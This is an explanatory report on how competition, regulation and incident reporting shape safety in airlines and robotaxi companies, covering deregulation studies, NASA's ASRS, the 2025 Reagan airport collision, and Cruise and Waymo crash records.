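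### Why small effects are hard to detect

Fatal crashes are so rare that a moderate loss of safety could go unnoticed for decades. In the mid-1990s, large American airlines made about 8 million flights a year and had 0.34 fatal accidents per million flights, or about 2.7 a year. If competition made flying 10% more dangerous, the expected number of fatal accidents over five years would rise from 13.6 to 15, but a total of that size typically varies by three or four through chance alone.

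Chance matters less over a longer period. With 400 expected accidents, the typical random variation is 20, so a 10% increase, which would add 40, would stand out. At 2.7 accidents a year, it would take almost 150 years to reach 400.

The safety of small groups of airlines is even harder to judge. New jet airlines made about 145,000 flights a year in the early 1990s. At the average risk, they would have had a 22% chance of at least one fatal accident in five years. At twice the average risk, the chance would have been only 39%, so they would probably still have had no fatal accidents. But a single fatal crash would have given them a fatal accident rate four times the average.

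### New airlines and maintenance

Early studies of new airlines disagreed for this reason. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found that passengers on new jet airlines had a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying on a flight in 1979–86, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–85, using accidents, inspection results, near-collisions and maintenance spending. They could not show that the new airlines were less safe, and found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance.

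The next group of new airlines did worse. Savage counted 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights at new jet airlines in 1991–95, 50% more than the 5.05 at established ones. But the new airlines' pilots broke flying rules less often.

Mark Kennet studied the complete histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, airlines waited longer between repair shop visits, as the critics had predicted, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Rose suggests that airlines may have learned to maintain engines more efficiently. Forty-two engines is a small sample, but accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85.

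Deregulation also led small "commuter" airlines, which mostly flew propeller planes, to replace jet service on many routes to small towns. These airlines had been far more dangerous, but in 1978 the FAA tightened their rules on training, maintenance and equipment. Oster (2012) gives their death rates by size of airline.

| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
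| 20 largest commuter airlines | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |

The 20 largest airlines already did what the new rules required, and their safety record barely changed at first. The smaller airlines had to change their practices, and their record improved by more than 60%. This suggests that the rules worked. Savage attributes more of the improvement to larger turboprop aircraft than to the rules, which may explain why the largest airlines improved later.

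Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air, more than half of them because commuter airlines replaced jet service. Cheaper flights also led people to fly instead of drive, which saved an estimated 200 to 300 lives a year on the roads. Both figures depend on rough assumptions, but even if the road estimate were several times too high, deregulation would still have saved lives overall, because driving was much more dangerous than flying.

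### Do poorer airlines crash more?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether financial pressure affects safety. The study related each airline's accident rate to its previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of mistaking a crash's financial effects for its cause. Rose also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

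A 7.6-percentage-point increase in the margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42 for an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s. The estimate was only weakly significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The result is therefore hard to attribute to some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

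The link between higher profits and better safety was strongest for small airlines and absent for the largest. An average airline in the sample had a fatal accident about once every six years, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that fall short of an accident. Among small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Among the largest, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, though careful airlines may report more of the incidents they have.

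Three-quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation. Savage says the result may reflect richer airlines buying safer jets sooner in the 1960s and 1970s, in which case it is weak evidence about price competition. *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, by Savage, describes mixed results from later studies. A study of 30 American airlines from 1980 to 2002 closely matched Rose's findings, but a study of 120 Canadian airlines found that small carriers with higher margins had more accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers who are just short of a target may be the most tempted to cut corners.

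### What a crash costs an airline

If passengers deserted airlines that crashed, even a cost-cutting airline would have a strong reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) measured how crashes affected American airlines' share prices and passenger numbers. For 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard between 1962 and 1985, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3% on the first day of trading after the crash, and 1.5% over two days. That was about $12 million in 1990 prices.

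Researchers estimated lost demand by comparing an airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic it would normally have expected. They found almost no effect before deregulation. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that airlines lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but this estimate was barely statistically significant.

The fall in share price is much smaller than the harm a crash causes. At the $3 million per life implied by airbag buyers' choices, the deaths of 50 people alone would be a loss of $150 million. The airline bears little of this loss because insurance covers most of its direct costs, although its premiums rise afterwards.

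Rose warns against concluding from passengers' weak reaction to ordinary crashes that reputation doesn't matter. Passengers who already expect an occasional crash learn little from one, so they have little reason to avoid the airline. They might still punish an airline that was clearly careless, and fear of this could keep airlines careful. The weak reaction is therefore consistent with reputation having a strong effect on safety or almost none.

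### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Carmakers eventually advertised their crash-test star ratings, but airlines almost never claim to be safer than a rival. One reason is that they could seldom prove it, because major American airlines have so few crashes and such similar safety records that the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

Airlines also fear reminding people that planes crash, just as GM worried that Ford's 1956 campaign would remind people that cars crash. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Gupta, 2020) reports that Airbus withdrew an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's because airlines objected so strongly.

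Some evidence suggests that a crash hurts every airline. A study of Taiwan between 1981 and 1999 found that an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months after a crash, while its rivals temporarily lost about 5% of theirs. If the airline had a fifth of the market, its own loss would equal 4.4% of all traffic and its rivals' losses another 4%, so almost half the loss would fall on airlines that had not crashed.

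American evidence is less clear. Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated that demand for other airlines fell slightly after a crash, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After the eight deadliest crashes, rivals may have gained about 1% for a month. Passengers do sometimes avoid the type of aircraft that crashed. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about a third of those who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided one in the first two weeks, but bookings were back to within 10% of normal within eight weeks.

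An airline has little to gain from a rival's crash and may lose by it, so it has a reason to help rivals avoid accidents. Fear of putting people off flying also discourages it from telling customers about any extra care it takes, so it may not be able to charge for that care.

### Hunt's study of AI in aviation

In a 2020 report for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Will Hunt examined whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI before it was safe. The report drew partly on interviews with people in the industry. According to Gupta's summary, Hunt found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some signs of a gentle race to the top. Companies used AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, but did not give it full control of a flight.

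Aviation companies had commercial reasons to automate more, since profit margins were thin and demand was volatile. But certification was slow, and regulators had no settled way to judge whether an AI system was safe enough to fly. Companies were waiting for standards before selling such systems. Hunt's findings therefore describe competition under a regulator that could refuse approval, and are weak evidence of how the same companies would behave without one.

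Five years later, the limits were still strict. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, wrote that aviation allowed AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and banned machine learning during flight. The FAA may be held back more by a lack of suitable tests than by a lack of legal authority. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the agency could already regulate AI on aircraft and in air traffic control, but needed to update how it checks and tests software, trains staff and licenses pilots.

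## How airlines came to share incident reports

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 diverting to Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather, flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's because the industry had no accepted way to pass such news from one company to another. United had no obvious commercial reason to keep the incident secret, since airlines don't advertise themselves as safer than their rivals.

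### The clearance that two crews misread

A controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach when it was still 44 miles from the airport. The captain thought this allowed the crew to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but only on its overhead view. The side view, which the crew seems to have relied on, began much closer to the runway and showed 1,800 feet. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the accident, the captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft then sank below 1,800 feet in turbulence and hit the ground at about 1,675 feet. If it had been a little over 100 feet higher, it might have narrowly missed the ground, as United's flight had.

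Pilots had grown used to controllers guiding them by radar. The captain believed a controller would set an altitude limit unless the whole descent was safe. The controllers did not class the flight as a "radar arrival", so they believed the crew was responsible for avoiding the ground. The NTSB found that "radar arrival" had no definition.

United's pilots discovered their mistake only after landing. They reported it to a new company programme that accepted anonymous reports, and someone also notified the FAA, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). Linda Connell, who later directed the national reporting system, says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the FAA said it "didn't know what to do with the information".

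TWA and the US Air Force had also warned the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach", though people usually tell this story as a failure to share. FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding. The NTSB did not accept this, and it listed the FAA's failure to clear up a confusion it had known about for years as a contributing factor. News of United's escape might have saved Flight 514, but a clearer rule from the FAA would have protected every airline's pilots, including those who never read the notice.

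### Why the FAA handed reporting to NASA

In May 1975 the FAA opened its own incident reporting programme. It promised not to discipline people who reported an incident promptly, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, deliberate misconduct or gross negligence. But pilots had to report themselves to the agency that could suspend their licences, and trust it to keep its promise. According to Connell, the programme received no reports in six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, told the FAA that some other organisation would have to receive the reports.

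The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which studied human error in flight but had no power to punish anyone. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it. The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of its results.

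The change of recipient probably explains most of that difference, but other things changed too. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, had fought inside the agency for stronger protection for people who reported. Unions and trade groups also helped design the new system and urged their members to use it, according to *ASRS*, an FAA paper on confidential reporting.

### What happens to a report

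Anyone who works in aviation can report their own mistake or a hazard they noticed. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of that month's reports. Private pilots and flight attendants sent most of the rest, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent about 3% each.

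William Reynard, a lawyer and pilot who directed NASA's incident reporting system from 1980 to 1996, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* how it handles each report. A lawyer reads the report first, looking for crimes and accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB with the names still attached, and tells the people who filed them that it has done so. Everything else goes to analysts who have worked as pilots or controllers. They may telephone the reporter to ask what happened and why.

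The analysts then cut off the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, stamp it with the date and mail it back to the reporter. They also delete the names of other people and companies, and anything that would identify the aircraft. They may write "ZZZ" in place of an airport's name. Until 1995 they also removed the make and model of the aircraft. A second analyst checks the file before it enters the database. The public can search a selection of the reports online.

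The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed. Suppose that a pilot climbs above an assigned altitude by mistake and a controller notices. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and a 1979 regulation prohibits it from using the report to punish anyone. It can still use the controller's evidence to find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

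- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days.

Reynard thought that a reporting system might survive without this waiver of penalties, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement. The FAA originally offered a broader waiver, then narrowed it in 1979 after a dispute about whether the system needed one. Reynard thought that keeping the broader version would eventually have destroyed the programme. People also report for reasons other than the waiver. Connell says that about 42% of reports do not involve broken rules.

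If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can investigate and fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. NASA does not check whether a report is true, and it cannot order anyone to act. These limits help people trust NASA, but they also mean that an alert has an effect only if the recipient chooses to act on it.

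### Airline programmes and pooled data

A national system that removes every name from its reports does little to help an airline fix its own procedures. Airlines therefore set up reporting programmes for their own staff, known in the United States as Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP). *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Duke, 2001) describes British Airways' programme as the model for these programmes. A committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews the reports, and the FAA has agreed in advance to limit the penalties. The FAA's air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

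Airlines also analyse the data that their aircraft record on ordinary flights. This reveals events that a crew did not notice or chose not to report. An airline can use the data to measure how often its aircraft approach a runway too fast, but it is more likely to learn why from a pilot's report.

An airline's own programme can fail as United's did in 1974, because what one company learns may not reach the others. According to the FAA's *ASRS*, a company may also be tempted to withhold information that would put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) addresses both problems by pooling airlines' records. Airlines send them to the MITRE Corporation, an outside contractor, which removes the identifying details, combines the data and gives members the overall results. An airline can see how it compares with the others without learning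 which rival did badly. ASIAS grew from 42 members in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| System | Source of the information | Who may see it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | The public, without identities | The FAA may not use reports to punish people |
| Airline reporting programmes | The airline's staff | The airline, its review committee and ASIAS | The FAA limits penalties |
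| Flight data analysis | Aircraft recorders | The airline and ASIAS | The airline keeps control of the raw data |
| ASIAS | Airlines, other operators and the FAA | Members, as combined results | MITRE removes identities first |

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, uses this kind of evidence to choose safety measures that its members adopt voluntarily.

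### Has reporting prevented accidents?

Reports have contributed to some changes. NASA says that ASRS reports helped shape the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical moments, and the training that teaches crews to work together and question one another. These are NASA's claims about its own programme, and others were working on the same problems.

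In a California case that is easier to trace, pilots reported that mirrors at a desert solar power plant were blinding them. ASRS issued an alert, the reports reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually changed how it angled the mirrors. Complaints then fell. The FAA had approved the plant, and no accident had drawn attention to the glare, so the problem might well have continued without the reports.

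It is much harder to say how many crashes the system has prevented. Reynard wrote that "it is impossible to document a non-event", and argued only that it was reasonable to believe that the system had saved lives. The number of reports doesn't help, because people choose whether to file them. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) gives a figure of about 32,000 reports a year for the late 1990s, and ASRS received 94,302 in 2017. Reports nearly tripled without flying becoming three times as dangerous, probably because more people had heard of the system and trusted it. For this reason, the FAA advises against using the database to measure trends, though it considers the reports very useful for finding hazards.

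An alert does not always lead to a repair. In the system's first three months, NASA sent 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108 of them, but a response might only explain why no change was needed. Corrie reports that a later evaluation by the FAA and NASA found the alert process needed improvement.

Other changes after Flight 514 make the effect of reporting even harder to isolate. The FAA ordered airlines to fit a ground proximity warning system by December 1975, four months before ASRS opened. It uses a radio signal to measure the aircraft's height above the ground and how fast that height is shrinking, and a recorded voice warns the crew if they are about to hit something. Flight 514 had only a simpler alarm, which sounded 500 feet above the ground, seven seconds before impact, and again at 100 feet. Crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell from one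 in every 3 million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The FAA gives the warning system and its more advanced successor much of the credit.

The FAA also told controllers to include altitude limits in their clearances, and mapmakers redesigned the charts. AOPA credits ASRS with helping to show that clearances needed clearer wording, but crash investigators had identified that problem before ASRS existed. The mandatory equipment and revised procedures therefore probably did more than incident reporting to prevent a repeat of the accident that inspired ASRS. Reporting is more likely to have helped with hazards that had not yet killed anyone.

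### The close calls near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. PSA Airlines was operating the jet for American Airlines.

The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a helicopter path over the Potomac River, where it was supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed about 75 feet beneath a jet on the normal descent path, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. Controllers therefore relied on helicopter pilots to see the jets and keep clear. That night the helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

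One airline knew about a near miss in 1974, whereas several organisations held records of many near misses before the 2025 collision. The NTSB searched those records for close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport.

| Record | Period | Close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
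| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Flight tracks for helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

Some of these records probably describe the same events, so adding them up would overstate the total. People had written to ASRS about helicopters flying above their altitude limits, controllers doing two jobs at once, and sudden turns to avoid helicopters on the approach to runway 33. On the night of the collision, the helicopter was too high, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and the jet was heading for runway 33.

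According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced in March 2025 that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" in 39 months, and said that the FAA could have used the data at any time. The figure counts every time a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Most of these were not near misses, and in many the pilots may have been safely watching each other. Only 85 (still about two a month) were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

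### Why nobody acted

The warnings were easy to miss in any single record. Pilots filed 16,116 reports about the airport through their airlines' programmes between 2020 and 2024, and about one in 190 concerned a close call with a helicopter. The usual measure of collision risk was also misleading. It counts how often TCAS, a system carried on airliners, orders pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft is too near. Reagan had 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, fewer than the national average of 21.7. But TCAS does not give them below about 900 feet, so the measure left out the place where Route 4 crossed the path to runway 33.

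PSA did most of what a careful airline should do. It reviewed its pilots' reports, analysed its flight data and checked the ASIAS results every month, although these arrived three to six months late. It had no access to the FAA's flight tracks and did not identify a raised risk of collision with helicopters. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further from the runway, but it also relied heavily on TCAS.

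The Army knew even less. It did not take part in ASIAS or collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety. Defense Department policy required such a programme, but nobody had funded it. A later study of flight tracks found that 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Other helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered TCAS orders in airliners, because no one had the job of telling them. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

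The FAA's air traffic branch had most of the evidence. One of its automated systems flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none as a near midair collision. Before the accident, the agency used its flight tracks mostly to study how efficiently traffic moved, not how close aircraft came to each other. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters investigators received from ASIAS conflicted with later ones. The FAA also had no standard definition of an encounter that was too close.

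Confidentiality made this somewhat worse. Even after the crash, investigators could obtain only summaries of the airline reports, and ASIAS does not normally examine individual events. But confidentiality did not prevent the use of the flight tracks, which belonged to the FAA and had no anonymous reporter to protect. Commercial rivalry explains even less, because information failed to pass between the Army and the FAA's air traffic branch, neither of which competes for passengers.

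Some controllers at the airport's tower had understood the danger without any of these databases. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 or closing the part beside the airport, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt it. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous spots on pilots' charts. According to Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), the agency refused because it used the term "hotspot" only for hazards on the ground.

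The FAA both ran the air traffic system and regulated it, and it required less of itself than of the airlines. Airlines had to warn other organisations about hazards they found, but the FAA's order on handling hazards at control towers did not require managers to involve anyone outside the agency. The FAA's rules also required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but it could not produce records of any such review for Washington.

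The evidence on whether staff felt safe to speak is mixed. Controllers at the tower said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and had filed about 40 reports a year. But a promise not to punish people for filing a report does not protect someone who keeps pressing managers to act on it. Some employees of the air traffic branch told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would not talk to the investigators until her retirement was final.

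According to Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the NTSB blamed the collision on where the FAA had placed the route, the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations, and a system that relied too much on pilots seeing one another. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in one. On 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, as the controllers had first proposed more than a decade earlier.

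## Robotaxi companies, 2018 to 2026

The FAA can order every airline flying a type of aircraft to address a danger found in one of them. The United States has no equivalent system for robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Federal law treats robotaxis as cars, so their makers certify them and NHTSA acts mainly through recalls. Some states add their own controls. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), for example, issues permits for testing and running driverless cars, and can restrict or suspend those permits.

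### The Uber and Cruise crashes

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the safety culture of Uber's self-driving unit "notoriously lax". Uber later had to sell the unit.

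GM's Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2023. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, reports that Cruise cars had driven through scenes where firefighters were working, and that in March 2023 one hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the size of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct measurements from the car's laser sensor.

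On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, so the car began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then filed a crash report that left out the dragging. According to Bauranov, the company lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and GM eventually shut it down.

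### Did the safer companies win?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare Uber and Cruise with Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo expanded cautiously, published more about its safety than it had to, and now leads the market. They think Waymo leads because of this approach, and that losing its permit was a major reason Cruise fell behind. They also include Tesla, which critics have often accused of using its customers as test drivers, but they wrote in 2025 that it was too early to know how much this would hurt the company.

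Without Tesla, the argument rests on three companies, which also differed in funding and technology. A company with better software tends to have fewer crashes and more customers, even if its managers care no more about safety than their rivals do. Cruise also depended on GM, which had many other uses for its money and might have closed Cruise even without the crash, though probably not so soon.

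The permit's role is easier to establish, because a robotaxi company can't carry passengers without one. The victims in both crashes were pedestrians, so passengers who cared only about their own safety had little reason to switch companies. The permit still let regulators penalize Cruise for harming someone who wasn't a customer. Cruise's failure is therefore better evidence that licensing encourages safety than that customer demand does.

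In September 2026 NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla had put on the road in Austin. Bode, a critic of Tesla who writes for the website Techdirt, reports that NHTSA expects makers of such vehicles to apply for an exemption from the safety standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had applied for and received one, but Tesla had not taken part in the process. An investigation does not prove that Tesla broke the rules, but if a company can skip the process without penalty, Zoox will have lost time to a rival by following it.

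### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
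| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 |
| Injury when vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |

The figures in the first two rows mean that Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo's researchers took the human figures from police records in the same cities and adjusted them for the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them. They did not raise the figure for serious injuries, which may make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. However, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and it cannot always get the report in time, which could have the opposite effect.

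Waymo chose these methods and has an interest in the result, but its crash data come from reports to NHTSA that other researchers can check. Insurance claims, which don't rely on police records, show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the average human driver. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only the newest human-driven cars, many of which have automatic braking.

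There is much less evidence about deaths. Bauranov counts two in Waymo's first 200 million miles. At the 2025 national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.2 over the same distance. Two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo's true rate is half the human rate or double it. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, where Waymo has driven little.

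The figures for human drivers also leave out freeways, so Waymo's comparison provides almost no evidence of how safe its cars are there, a gap that became important in 2026.

### The same failures again

Bauranov argues that Cruise's crash should have changed the whole industry but did not. Eight months later, a Waymo car struck a metal barrier during a turn. It kept driving toward the side of the road with the barrier caught on it and scraped five parked vehicles. In the two years after the Cruise crash, other robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

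These examples don't show how often such failures happen. Human drivers pass school buses too, and Bauranov gives no rate for humans or robotaxis. Waymo was also driving more every month, so the number of incidents could rise even as each mile became safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to separate changes in safety from changes in mileage, using California figures from December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall while the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average of 1.67 incidents per million miles over 23.4 million miles implies only about 39 incidents, and some of those happened outside California.

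Pulling over after a crash is often right, because a robotaxi that stops in the road can block it for hours. In one case, about 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company trapped another driver. The error in the Cruise crash was that the car moved when its software had not recognized that someone was underneath.

Still, Bauranov's complaint applies even when the crash rate is low. One person cannot learn from another's memory, but a robotaxi company can change the software in its whole fleet at once. A recurring fault therefore suggests that the company has not solved it, or has not tried hard enough.

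Waymo has had repeated trouble with freeway roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways, after incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). It suspended freeway driving but had resumed it by the autumn. Its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

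The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the risk an "imminent hazard to public safety". Before it can return, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later in November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways.

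Waymo had learned of the problem with construction zones from its own cars by June, so it did not need a warning from a rival. It probably also knew about the Cruise crash, which had been national news. By contrast, the pilots in the TWA crash of 1974 had never heard of United's narrow escape. Waymo lacked a working solution, and nobody made it prove that it had one before its cars went back on the freeway.

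### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers and robotaxi companies to report certain crashes. It covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. Companies must report serious crashes within five days and other crashes involving driverless systems monthly, according to NHTSA.

Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that companies can ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. A rival trying to learn from a crash would need these details most. Waymo's written accounts are public, though Bauranov finds them limited, while Tesla's are blacked out in NHTSA's database. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous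 & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla reported a crash in mid-2026 that the filing classed as a collision involving a remote operator. Without the full account, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the operator, the software or a poor connection was to blame.

NHTSA eased its crash-reporting order in June 2025. It dropped a requirement to report the worst crashes within one day, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and stopped requiring reports of minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, according to ASA's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). Fewer trivial reports may make the serious ones easier to study. But the number of reported crashes could now fall without any car becoming safer, so comparisons of crash counts before and after the change need care. In *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*,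 Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order, which the incoming Trump administration had considered scrapping, but complained that the changes did little about companies that underreport crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting the reports for another three years. The order still does not cover near misses, sensor failures or moments when a remote operator has to take over. Robotaxi companies also have nothing like aviation's confidential system for reporting close calls. The Cruise case showed that a regulator that relies on a company's own account of a crash can miss the most important facts.

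### Orders that would apply to every company

Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue safety directives to all robotaxi companies at once. A recall covers vehicles that share a defect. This works well for a faulty ignition switch but less well for software, because two companies can write different code and still make the same mistake. A directive would describe the dangerous behaviour and let each company find its own fix.

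After the Cruise crash, NHTSA could have told every company to test whether its cars would move with a person trapped underneath, fix any fault, and prove by a set date that the fix worked. The FAA did something similar in 1975, when it made Boeing and Lockheed change their cabin floors after the crash of a DC-10, a rival manufacturer's plane.

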